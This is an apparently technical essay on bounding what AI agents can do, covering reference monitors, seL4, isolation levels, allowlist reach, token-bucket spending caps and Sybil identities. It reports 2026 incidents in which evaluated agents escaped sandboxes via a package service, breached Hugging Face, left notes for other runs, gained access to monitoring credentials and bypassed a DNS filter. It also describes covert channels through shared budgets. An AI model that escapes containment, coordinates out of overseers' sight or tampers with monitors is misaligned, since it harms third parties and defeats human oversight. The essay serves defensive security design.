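| Must work correctly | Interception code, provenance records, monitor | Operating system kernel, tracer, temporary file layer, network proxy, inference of actions, Lean's checker, compiler and runtime | Host application, enforcement code, operating system with its file permissions and process isolation |
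| Assumed about the agent | May attempt any action | May issue any command | Unreliable and open to manipulation, but not itself malicious |
| Claim | Denied actions never execute, if interception and records are complete | Proved properties of the policy engine and one policy | No formal guarantee |

FORGE's list is the shortest, but its trusted computing base is not necessarily the smallest, because the list omits the operating system, on which the interception code plainly depends. Palumbo and colleagues also exclude from their guarantee policies that allow the agent to change the monitor or its rules, so whoever writes the policy is partly responsible for tamper-resistance. If a team lets its agent edit any file on the server, the guarantee no longer applies, even if every component works.

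Jin and colleagues state that their software offers no protection if an attacker controls the host, its kernel or the user account running the software. It also cannot ensure that an outside service behaves correctly after a request goes through. They do not trust tool outputs, plugin descriptions or the model's plans, and they do not count natural-language instructions as a security boundary.

Agentao's published decision procedure also shows why Tether's theorem about the order of rules is useful. Agentao checks the host's rules in sequence and applies the first match, so a narrow prohibition never takes effect if a broader permission comes before it. Agentao reduces the risk by checking fixed safety rules and the current run's prohibitions first, but an operator must still order the remaining rules correctly to avoid this mistake, which is impossible in Tether.

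### A verified kernel and its assumptions

All three designs run on an operating system, and the kernel of a general-purpose one such as Linux has tens of millions of lines of code. Nobody can analyse that much code completely, so a monitor on top of it does not fully meet Anderson's third requirement. Meeting it requires a much smaller kernel, like seL4, which provides only the most basic services, such as separating programs' memory and passing messages between them, and leaves everything else to ordinary programs.

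Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported the proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. They proved that the C code does only what its abstract specification permits. The kernel therefore never crashes or writes beyond the end of a memory buffer, whatever system calls a program makes. Later proofs showed that in a correctly configured system, programs cannot read or change each other's data without the necessary rights. For some processors, the proofs also cover the machine code, so the compiler need not be trusted.

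The conclusions depend on several assumptions:

- The processor and memory behave as their description states. A flipped bit in the kernel's memory would violate this.
- The start-up code, which prepares the machine before the kernel takes over, leaves it in the right state. The same trust applies to the short pieces of assembly code and to the handling of the processor's caches.
- Devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. Many network cards and disks can write to memory directly, so the system has to restrict them by hardware or trust the software that controls them.
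- Timing lies outside the confidentiality proof. A program might still pass on a secret by varying how long it keeps the processor or a cache busy.

If the team ran the agent and the gateway as separate programs on seL4, they could rely on the proof, rather than an assumption, that the agent cannot alter the gateway's memory, provided the assumptions above hold and access rights are configured correctly. They would still need to check the gateway's arithmetic.

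Experience with other verified software suggests that the remaining faults are probably where verified code meets unverified code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly at this boundary, and none was in the distributed protocols that the proofs covered. The hard links in Tether's red-team test were a similar gap.

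### Whether the specification is the right one

A machine can check a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, but the proof provides no evidence that the specification matches what people want. Checking that would require comparing the formal text with people's intentions, which nobody has written down in full.

A team that wants to limit its bill could prove, for example, that the total recorded by the gateway never exceeds 50 dollars a day. The bill could still exceed that amount, because the provider may charge for failed requests that the gateway does not record. Likewise, Tether's theorem about secret data covers only files labelled Secret. A file of passwords that matches none of the labelling rules receives the default label, so the agent could read it and the theorem would still hold.

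Translating ordinary language into formal rules introduces further errors. FORGE can use a language model to write the Datalog rules from a text policy, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that the model may omit or invent conditions. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text, though neither check is a proof. Proving general properties of a policy, as Sistla and colleagues did, also helps, because a property such as "no data reaches a blocked host" is much easier to compare with one's intentions than 24 interacting rules. Somebody still has to think of the property and list the blocked hosts.

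### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers want to extend such proofs from the enforcer to the behaviour of AI systems as a whole. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that this is the only path to controlling AI more capable than people. Their central argument is that no intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible. They propose hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Advanced AI would write the programs and the proofs. People would need to trust only the specification, the hardware and a small proof checker, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one.

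*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out, and the world model may include explicit uncertainty. In a guarantee of the form A ⇒ P, the world model is part of A.

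Andrew Dickson disputes that step in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only through a model that is at best approximate. The threats that worry people most, such as an AI-designed pathogen, depend on biology and human behaviour too complex to model precisely enough. Even a good model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions, which are rarely available. A certificate for a physical machine also holds only while the machine is unaltered, so somebody would have to keep inspecting it. Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time to help.

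The objection has a long history in computer science. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that one can prove theorems about an algorithm as an abstract object, but not about what a physical machine will do when it runs the program.

Tegmark and Omohundro are right that the labour of proving is becoming less of an obstacle, and Tether's machine-written proofs are a modest example. But Dickson objects to the model and the measurements, and easier proofs do not improve either. How much his objection matters depends on the property being proved. A spending cap or a ban on certain network addresses restricts digital actions that can be defined exactly. Proving that such a limit holds requires a model of a computer, which engineers designed to behave predictably and can test. The seL4 assumptions show that even this model has gaps, but they are few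 enough to list. Proving that "the agent's emails harm nobody" would require a model of everyone who might read them, which no reference monitor has.

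## Isolation and the openings it leaves

FORGE and Tether examine what an agent tries to do. Isolation takes effect earlier, by running the agent in an environment without most of the machine's files, programs and connections. If the coding agent's environment contains neither the gateway's settings nor a direct route to the API provider, the team needs no rule against editing the settings or calling the provider. The guarantee then depends on whatever keeps the environment closed and on every opening the team deliberately leaves.

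### What an isolated agent shares with its host

The weakest form of isolation is an ordinary *process*, a running program with its own memory and a user account that limits which files it can open. The process shares nearly everything else with the other programs on the machine, so one wrong file permission can expose the gateway's key.

A *container* gives a program its own view of the machine, with a separate file tree, process list and network settings. The host's kernel still handles every system call made inside the container. Linux has several hundred system calls, and a flaw in the kernel's code for one of them can give an agent in the container control of the host.

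A *user-space kernel*, such as Google's gVisor, reduces this exposure. It is an ordinary program that runs between the container and the host, handles most system calls itself, and passes only a limited selection to the host's kernel. To escape, an attacker usually needs one flaw in this program and another in how the host's kernel handles the calls it still receives.

A *virtual machine* runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. An agent that takes over that kernel still has to get past the *hypervisor*, the software that divides the real hardware among virtual machines. A *micro virtual machine* simulates only the few devices a server program needs, which leaves less code that could contain a flaw.

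The strongest form of isolation is a separate machine with no network connection, an arrangement often called an *air gap*. The machine shares no running software with other machines, so an attack has to arrive in the files people carry in or with the machine itself.

| Isolation | Shared with the host | Must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Kernel, file system, installed programs, network address | Kernel, file permissions, every program with higher rights |
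| Container | Kernel | Kernel, container software and its settings |
| User-space kernel | Part of the host kernel's interface | User-space kernel, that part of the host kernel, settings |
| Virtual machine | Processor, memory chips, hypervisor | Hypervisor, simulated devices, processor, settings |
| Separate machine without a network | Building, power supply, staff, storage media | Staff, the files they carry, the machine's own hardware |

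This order assumes that each option is configured equally carefully. If a virtual machine can write to a host folder that contains the gateway's settings, the agent inside it can raise its own spending limit without attacking the hypervisor.

The language model usually runs elsewhere, on servers with many GPUs, and sends commands to the isolated environment over a network. That connection is an opening too, and the environment cannot work without it.

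### What an allowlist guarantees

A coding agent needs outside access to install packages and deliver its finished code, so the team has to allow some connections out of its environment. The team usually does this with an *allowlist*, which names the services the environment may contact, and a firewall blocks all others.

Let *D* be the set of services on the list, and let *N*(*s*) be the set of systems that a service *s* can contact. The agent's *reach* *R* is the smallest set that contains *D* and contains *N*(*s*) for every *s* in *R*. To find *R*, the team starts with *D*, adds everything those services can contact, and repeats this step for the newly added systems until nothing new appears.

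The firewall guarantees only that the agent's first contact is with a service in *D*. If the agent can make that service, *s*, send requests of the agent's choosing, it can also use *N*(*s*), and the same can happen at the next system. In the worst case, the agent can affect everything in *R*.

Suppose the list's only entry is an internal package server that downloads software from the public internet. *D* then has one member, but *R* may include the entire internet. To make a stronger guarantee, the team must assume that the server sends out only legitimate package requests, whatever the agent sends to it. That assumption makes the server part of the trusted computing base.

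Even a service with no flaws can extend the agent's reach. The gateway in the spending example forwards requests to an API provider, and some providers offer web search as an option in a request. Unless the gateway blocks that option, an agent whose only opening is the gateway can search the web within its 50-dollar budget. An allowlist entry for a large public site gives the agent access to everything people have stored there. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence*, an overly permissive allowlist let Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 retrieve benchmark answers from the code-hosting site GitHub during a security test.

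The team can shrink *R* by limiting what the listed services can contact. A package server with a fixed collection of packages and no outside connection has an empty *N*(*s*), so taking it over gives the agent no further reach. The agent then has to do without packages that aren't in the collection, and someone has to keep the collection up to date.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI's test environment had an opening of this kind when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, each run had its own container. The agents could install software through Artifactory, an internally hosted package service that could itself contact the internet.

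OpenAI (2026) correctly stated in an update on 28 July that the environment had not given the models direct internet access, but the company had also assumed that the package service would not provide indirect access. Agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the service. They then looked on Hugging Face for solutions to their test tasks, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

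On 9 July, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked its direct attempt to reach the internet. It got out through the package service, which it could already reach from inside the sandbox, so stronger containers alone would not have closed this route. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out, but its tests had not revealed the flaws in the package service.

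OpenAI had several opportunities to notice the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through the package service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to the evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the package service unavailable, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the flaws they had found.

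The evaluations resumed on 7 July. The repairs had fixed particular flaws, but the rebuilt service was still connected to the internet, and agents got online again on 8 July through another previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert the previous day about unusual use of the package service's credentials. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

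By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The monitoring therefore may not have met Anderson's requirement that an enforcer be tamper-proof either.

OpenAI stopped the evaluation and removed the package service from the research environment. It required every workload there to run in a micro virtual machine and at first denied all outgoing connections. Its longer-term plan adds a second, independent layer of network isolation and prevents workloads from changing their own network boundaries. OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which had not covered these evaluations. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts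 are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. However, it had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how quickly they would detect an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

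### Isolation between runs

OpenAI also assumed that most runs were isolated from one another, but they were not, even before any agent exploited a flaw. Many runs shared credentials for the package service, which allowed uploads as well as downloads. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI states that the agents built this message board with the credentials they had been given, without exploiting a vulnerability.

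For a single agent, permission to write to the package store looks harmless, because a stray text file damages nothing. It matters only when another run can read the file. A guarantee of isolation therefore has to cover the group:

**For any two different runs *i* and *j*, nothing that *i* does changes what *j* can observe.**

This is an information-flow rule, so a monitor that watches one run at a time cannot enforce it. The environment's design can enforce it by giving each run its own store or by preventing every run from writing to the common one. The team also has to look for less obvious shared components, such as caches, log files and databases, where one run can leave data that another can read.

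The effect of shared storage can be large. Suppose 100 runs take place one after another, and each has a 1% chance of discovering a way out on its own. If the runs are separate, the expected number that get out is one. If every run reads the notes of earlier runs and uses any way out they describe, run *k* gets out unless all of the first *k* runs fail to find one. The expected number is then

Σ (1 − 0.99ᵏ) ≈ 37, summing over *k* = 1 to 100.

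Some real agents do not take part, such as those of OpenAI's agents that read the message board and declined to join. But the calculation shows why testing one agent in an empty environment can greatly underestimate the risk from a hundred agents.

The group also includes runs that have already finished. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage and used it to regain administrator access. Replacing the containers between runs would not have prevented this, because the storage remained. Responders eventually disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

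Training can carry behaviour from one run to the next even if someone deletes every file. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI found that this training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their environment, which may have contributed to what they did in July.

Agents with internet access can use the internet itself as shared storage. In the AISI tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, according to OpenAI's (2026) account of incidents at outside testers.

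### One contractor's open connection

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own security tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three of the four break-ins by Claude models mentioned earlier. These three affected three organisations and happened over six runs, in environments operated by Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers.

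Anthropic had assumed that the test machines had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open without either company knowing, so there was no barrier for the models to break.

The earliest of the six runs took place in April, so the false assumption had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not detected the activity either. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs. Someone reading 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Trying to open an outside web page from a test machine would probably have revealed the connection at once. Anthropic lists checking all internet access paths beforehand as one measure that could have prevented the incidents.

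Even the review was incomplete. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the fourth case dated from January but came to light only in August.

Anthropic stopped all its security evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It plans to expand continuous monitoring of transcripts, improve its investigation tools and check its contractors more rigorously.

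Irregular's other customers had relied on the same assumption. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also reached the internet during tests that were supposed to be offline. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site. Meta reported a similar incident and also attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

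Three developers could each have claimed that their tests ran offline, but all three claims depended on one contractor's configuration. Having three claims instead of one added no protection against an error in that configuration, just as running three identical computers adds none against a flaw they share.

Irregular acknowledges that it provided internet access "unintentionally" and blames human oversight, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. It normally checks that a fictional target does not share its name with a real company. It has since corrected the problems and plans better documentation of its test setups, better log monitoring and threat models that account for models acting outside their task. OpenAI announced a review of its agreements with outside testers on isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop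 a test.

In a statement reported in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular emphasised that this was not a "sandbox escape". The distinction affects the remedy, because a stronger sandbox would not have helped if its operator had connected it to the internet by mistake.

### The DNS-filter incident of 20 September

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI hardened its research environments. In this training run, the agent was supposed to have no live internet access, and its web requests went to an offline copy of the web. OpenAI's *safety case*, the written argument that the run was safe, rested on two assumptions: the model could not reach the live internet, and monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's incident report on both.

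The first assumption was false because there was a gap in the filter for the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. DNS is so basic that a team can easily forget that it is one of the agent's openings. The set *D* has to include everything the environment can contact, whether or not it is on the allowlist.

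The second assumption held but was not enough. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. A promise to limit how long an agent stays connected depends on the alert, the decision and the shutdown all working.

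OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented this access, and restricted DNS queries to a short list of domains and record types. It also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided not to resume training the model involved. OpenAI considered the incident much less severe than some earlier ones, but important because it was the first since the hardening.

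### Whether a physical gap would have held

These incidents may have happened because the companies built their test environments badly. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said the appropriate environment for OpenAI's July test was "completely air-gapped away from the internet". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, described OpenAI as perhaps "a little sloppy" with its evaluations.

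This reading is convincing for the incidents at Irregular. The company believes that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most of them. The reading also fits much of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI didn't know about the flaws in the package service, but it knew it was testing models' ability to break into software, and the service it gave those models had internet access.

A true air gap would have protected Hugging Face and the other outside organisations. It also depends on a simpler assumption, that the machine has no network connection, which a person can check by looking for cables and radio equipment. The network rules of a large cluster are harder to check because they may run to thousands of lines and change every day.

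But an air gap around the whole cluster would not have separated the runs inside it. Agents could still have used the shared package store to pass messages to each other and attacked OpenAI's internal systems. The gap would also have to enclose the GPU servers that run the model, because otherwise the connection carrying the model's commands would cross it.

Some work needs an outside connection. Irregular argues that tests without internet access can be less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. An assistant cannot send email or make payments from behind an air gap.

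The other reading is that nobody can guarantee correct configuration at scale. OpenAI notes that environments change rapidly and that gaps can arise from human error or from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. The September incident is strong evidence for this view because it happened after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening these controls.

OpenAI later set teams of agents to attack its environments. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and communication between isolated tasks among the findings. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that its agents found unknown software flaws and misconfigurations, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed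 training on 1 October.

OpenAI also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort, or routes where the monitors would notice the agent only after it had got out. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, separately found an exploit that could have kept hundreds of agent actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

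The evidence supports using an air gap for dangerous tests that need no outside service, with separate storage for each run. If an agent needs a connection, the team can at least run a program inside the environment that tries to reach forbidden destinations, and not start the agent if any attempt succeeds. This check would probably have caught the open connection at Irregular. But it only covers the routes someone thought to try, so it might well have missed the flaws in OpenAI's package service.

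A second layer of protection helps if it fails independently of the first. In that case, if each layer has a 1% chance of being open, the chance that both are open is 0.01%. But suppose the same engineer configures both, and each layer's 1% is the chance that this engineer wrongly believes a test needs internet access. That one mistake opens both layers, so the chance that both are open is also close to 1%.

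## Limits on computing time, storage, network use and spending

Isolation determines which resources an agent can reach, but not how much of them it uses. A coding agent that has permission to write to its working folder, as it needs to, can fill the disk with log files. A web service that shares the disk then can't save its data, even though the agent hasn't touched the service's files. File permissions only allow or deny access, so limiting the amount an agent writes requires someone to set a maximum and an enforcer to track usage against it.

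### Rate limits and quantity limits in Aroma

Java programs run on a virtual machine, which in this case means a program that carries out another program's instructions and can therefore count them. Suri, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *State Capture and Resource Control for Java*, point out two gaps in the security model of Java 2. A host could let a program use the disk or the network, but it could not state how much the program might use, and it could not withdraw the permission while the program ran. They built their own virtual machine, Aroma, for the NOMADS mobile-agent system. It offers two kinds of limit:

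| Resource | Rate limits | Quantity limits |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Instructions per millisecond, or a percentage of processor time | None |
| Disk | Bytes read and bytes written per millisecond | Space occupied, total bytes read, total bytes written |
| Network | Bytes read and bytes written per millisecond | Total bytes read, total bytes written |

When a disk or network operation would exceed a rate limit, Aroma delays it until the limit allows it. Aroma doesn't report the delay unless the program requests that information. When an operation would exceed a quantity limit, Aroma refuses it and reports an error, which the program has to handle.

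A system needs to limit both how fast an agent uses a resource and how much it uses in total. An agent limited to writing one megabyte per second hardly disturbs other users, but it can write 86.4 gigabytes a day and fill a 500-gigabyte disk in under six days. A total limit of 50 gigabytes keeps the disk from filling up, but it still allows a burst of writing that slows down other users, just as a total limit on processor-hours allows a burst of computation.

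Aroma limits only the rate at which an agent uses the processor, whereas the D'Agents system of Gray and colleagues limited only the total. An agent in an endless loop that is limited to 10% of one processor does little harm in any given second, but it uses 2.4 processor-hours a day until someone stops it.

A processor limit stated in instructions per millisecond means the same on every computer, so an agent's owner can predict how long a job will take. A limit stated as a percentage gives the host's owner better control over that machine.

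Limiting processor use slowed programs by 6.6% to 6.9%, while the disk and network limits slowed them very little. Aroma was already slow, however, because it lacked the compiler that speeds up other Java virtual machines. In a faster virtual machine, the same counting would probably take up a larger share of the running time.

Administrators can change the limits while an agent runs. Suri, Groth and Bradshaw (2001) used this ability in *While You're Away* to lend idle office computers to other people's programs. The limits protect the computer's owner against "malicious or buggy agents". When the owner comes back, the system moves the guest program and its complete state to another machine, so the owner gets the whole computer back and the guest program loses no work.

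### Control groups and disk quotas

Linux offers similar limits through *control groups*, which organise processes in a hierarchy and distribute resources among them (Heo, 2015, *Control Group v2*). When an agent starts a process, that process begins in the agent's own group. The kernel can limit how much processor time the group gets in each short period, how much memory it uses, how fast it uses the disk and how many processes it contains.

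The kernel enforces each limit differently. A group that has used up its processor time for one period must wait for the next. When a group reaches its memory limit, the kernel first frees whatever memory it can without harm, and if that is not enough, it kills one of the group's processes. If a group already has its maximum number of processes, any attempt to start another fails.

These limits contain the test script that keeps restarting itself, because every copy counts towards the limits of the agent's group, including copies in its subgroups. The script still ruins the agent's own job, but it doesn't take memory from the web service. This assumes that the agent has no administrator rights, which would let it raise the limits.

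A cap on one group reserves nothing for another. On a server with 64 gigabytes of memory and twenty groups capped at 8 gigabytes each, eight groups can fill the memory without exceeding their caps. To guarantee 4 gigabytes to the web service, the caps of all the other groups must add up to at most 60 gigabytes, or the kernel must set memory aside for the service. In *Strong mobility and fine-grained resource control in NOMADS*, Suri, Bradshaw and colleagues present resource control as a way both to guarantee quality of service and to prevent denial of service. For either purpose, the operator has to set a limit for each agent and add up the limits of all agents.

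Control groups do not limit disk space, so administrators use file-system quotas for that. The US National Radio Astronomy Observatory gives each observer 5 terabytes, according to its user guide *Resource Limits and Data Retention*. Data in large project areas counts towards a separate group quota, so an observer who works on two large projects can use well over 5 terabytes without exceeding the personal quota. To work out the most disk space an observer could use, an administrator has to check both kinds of quota.

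### The token bucket

The team's 50-dollar limit on API spending is a quantity limit that resets every midnight. Many API providers let customers set such a limit, though a team should check whether it stops requests or only sends a warning. Like the daily cap on transfers, a daily spending limit allows an agent to spend twice the limit within a few minutes around midnight.

A *token bucket* avoids this by combining a rate limit and a quantity limit in one counter. The bucket holds at most *b* dollars and refills at *r* dollars an hour until it is full. The gateway deducts the price of each request it allows, and refuses or delays a request if the bucket holds too little.

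Let *L*(*s*) be the amount in the bucket at time *s*. In the *t* hours after *s*, at most *rt* dollars flow in. The agent can spend only money that was in the bucket at the start or flowed in later, minus whatever is left at the end:

spending in *t* hours ≤ *L*(*s*) + *rt* − *L*(*s* + *t*) ≤ *b* + *rt*.

The last step holds because the bucket never contains more than *b* or less than zero. With *b* = 20 dollars and *r* = 5 dollars an hour, the agent can spend at most 20 + 5 × 24 = 140 dollars in any 24-hour period. The bound also applies to shorter periods, so the agent can spend at most 20.83 dollars in any ten minutes.

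To limit spending to 50 dollars in any 24 hours while keeping the 20-dollar bucket, the team has to reduce the refill rate to 1.25 dollars an hour. An agent that empties the bucket in one burst must then wait 16 hours for it to fill again. A larger bucket would allow larger bursts but require an even slower refill.

The proof assumes that the gateway knows the price of a request before letting it through. With language models, the price depends on the length of the answer, which nobody knows in advance. A gateway that deducts the price afterwards may let through *k* requests at once, each costing up to *m* dollars, while the bucket is nearly empty. The bound then rises to *b* + *rt* + *km*. For example, ten simultaneous requests of up to one dollar each raise the bound by 10 dollars. The gateway can restore the original bound by deducting the maximum price first and returning the difference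 when the actual price is known.

### A cap on the whole group

Twenty agents with separate buckets of this size can together spend 20 × 140 = 2,800 dollars a day, even though each stays within its limit. If an agent can start further agents and each receives a new bucket, total spending has no upper bound.

A second bucket, shared by the whole group, solves this problem. The gateway lets a request through only if the agent's bucket and the group's bucket each contain enough to cover it. If the group's bucket holds 60 dollars and refills at 10 dollars an hour, the group can spend at most 300 dollars a day, however many agents it contains.

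But three busy agents can now use up the group's money and leave the other seventeen with nothing. Yu and Gligor (1988), in *A Formal Specification and Verification Method for the Prevention of Denial of Service*, call this an *undesirable dependency*, in which otherwise unrelated users depend on each other's behaviour only because they draw on the same supply. The team could instead reserve half a dollar an hour for each of the twenty agents. No agent could then use up another's share, but an agent with a large job could not use the money that idle agents leave unspent.

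Agents can also use a shared budget to pass messages. An agent that has read a secret file can use up the group's money to signal "yes" or leave it alone to signal "no", and another agent can read the signal by checking whether its own request goes through. Yu and Gligor warn that it would be "ironic" to prevent denial of service with quotas that open many new covert channels. Separate budgets avoid this problem, so a team has to decide whether it is more worried about the total bill or about leaks between agents.

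### Cheap identities

To apply a group cap, the enforcer must be able to identify which agents belong to the group. This is easy on a single server because the operating system starts every process and records which process requested it. A network service can identify agents only by their account names and keys. If it gives every new account $5 of free use, someone who opens a thousand accounts gets $5,000 worth, and an agent with a browser and an email address might open them without human help.

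Douceur concludes in *The Sybil Attack* that, in practice, such a service can't recognise that many identities belong to one participant unless a central authority vouches for the identities. The model favours the defenders by assuming that every message arrives, the cryptography works, and nobody can flood the network.

Without an authority, two participants can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something that one alone could not. The service might send each of them a puzzle to solve within a time limit, such as finding digits to attach to a given random number so that a hash function turns the result into a binary number ending in many zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, but checking an answer takes a single calculation. The time limit is set so that one participant with the same computing power as either of them could not solve both puzzles.

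This test fails when participants are unequal. If the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest permitted computer, an attacker with fifty times its resources can solve fifty puzzles and present fifty identities. The service must also test everyone at the same moment. If it tests newcomers as they arrive, an attacker can solve one puzzle after another and collect unlimited identities. The service can test storage indefinitely by repeatedly requesting pieces of data it told each participant to store, but this takes up most of the participants' storage.

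Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't help either. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, three colluding members can admit as many invented identities as they like. A single attacker with the resources of four minimal computers can do the same after obtaining three identities by solving puzzles. Even an attacker with one minimal computer can gain extra identities if the members do not coordinate their tests. With 100 honest members and five required to vouch for each newcomer, the attacker can approach twenty groups of five, one after another, and present a different identity to each.

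Douceur's result does not rule out a system whose participants have nearly equal resources, test all identities at the same time, and require more vouchers for each identity than there are faulty participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic for a large system.

The authority need not be an official registry. Some systems identify a computer by its internet address and so rely on the organisations that allocate addresses. This reliance is easy to overlook, and Douceur notes that privacy features proposed for the newer address system IPv6 would undermine it. Any authority must ensure that each participant gets only one identity. *The Sybil Attack* offers no method for this, as *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* observes. In practice it takes a manual or in-person check, which is expensive for large systems. The authority must also find and cancel stolen identities.

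Whoever pays is the natural authority for the team's own agents. If the gateway holds the only key and adds up all spending under it, the total doesn't depend on how many names the agents use. The provider has a harder problem because it has to tell its customers apart.

### How long another tenant has to wait

The web service on the shared server needs the processor soon enough to answer within two seconds. The simplest arrangement with a provable waiting time is to serve the tenants in turn. Let *n* tenants share one processor core, each for at most *q* milliseconds at a time. In the worst case, a tenant has just missed its turn and all the others use their full time, so it waits at most

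(*n* − 1)*q*.

With 20 tenants and turns of 10 milliseconds, a tenant waits at most 190 milliseconds for each turn. If the web service needs 50 milliseconds of processing per answer, it needs five turns, which take at most one second in total, including the waiting. The service meets its deadline with up to 40 tenants and can miss it with 41.

The proof relies on a hardware timer that interrupts the running program when its time is up. The timer works without the program's cooperation, so the bound holds for a hostile agent as well as a broken one. But the bound requires a fixed *n*. If the system gives a turn to every process instead of every tenant, the agent can start 100 copies of itself. With 119 processes, the wait for one turn rises to 1.18 seconds, and an answer can take 5.95 seconds. Without a limit on the number of processes, the waiting time has no limit either. Control groups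 correct this by dividing the time among the groups first, so that the agent's 100 copies share a single turn.

The server must also limit the number of tenants, because it can guarantee a two-second wait to 40 tenants but not a fixed wait to everyone who might want to join. Yu and Gligor's definition of denial of service allows the server to turn tenants away. They define it as one group of authorised users making a service unavailable to another group for longer than the intended and advertised waiting time.

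The bound also covers only the processor. If the coding agent has locked a database table that the web service needs, the web service still gets its turns on time but can't use them until the agent releases the lock, which may never happen. If no tenant could hold the lock for more than 100 milliseconds and the tenants queued for it in order, the same formula would give a maximum wait of 1.9 seconds. However, while a processor can be switched between programs at almost any point, taking a lock from a program halfway through a change may leave the table inconsistent.

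### Why fair access is not enough

Yu and Gligor worked out what else a shared service needs for every request to eventually succeed. Their main example is an allocator, a program that hands out units of a resource and takes them back. An allocator might manage a server with eight GPUs, where most jobs need one and a large training job needs all eight.

A *fairness policy* ensures that a request does not wait forever if the resources it needs keep becoming available. It does not help a training job that needs eight GPUs if eight are never free at once. Whenever a small job ends, another small job may take its GPU. The training job then never starts, even though no single allocation is unfair to it.

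Yu and Gligor therefore add a *simultaneity policy*, which requires that all the conditions a request needs hold at the same time at some point. They give two versions of the allocator that satisfy it. In the first, requests queue strictly in order, so when the training job reaches the front, all requests behind it wait while the GPUs become free one by one. This is simple but leaves GPUs idle. In the second, smaller jobs may overtake the training job, but the allocator counts the training job's attempts to get its GPUs. After a set number, it makes all other jobs wait until the training job has them.

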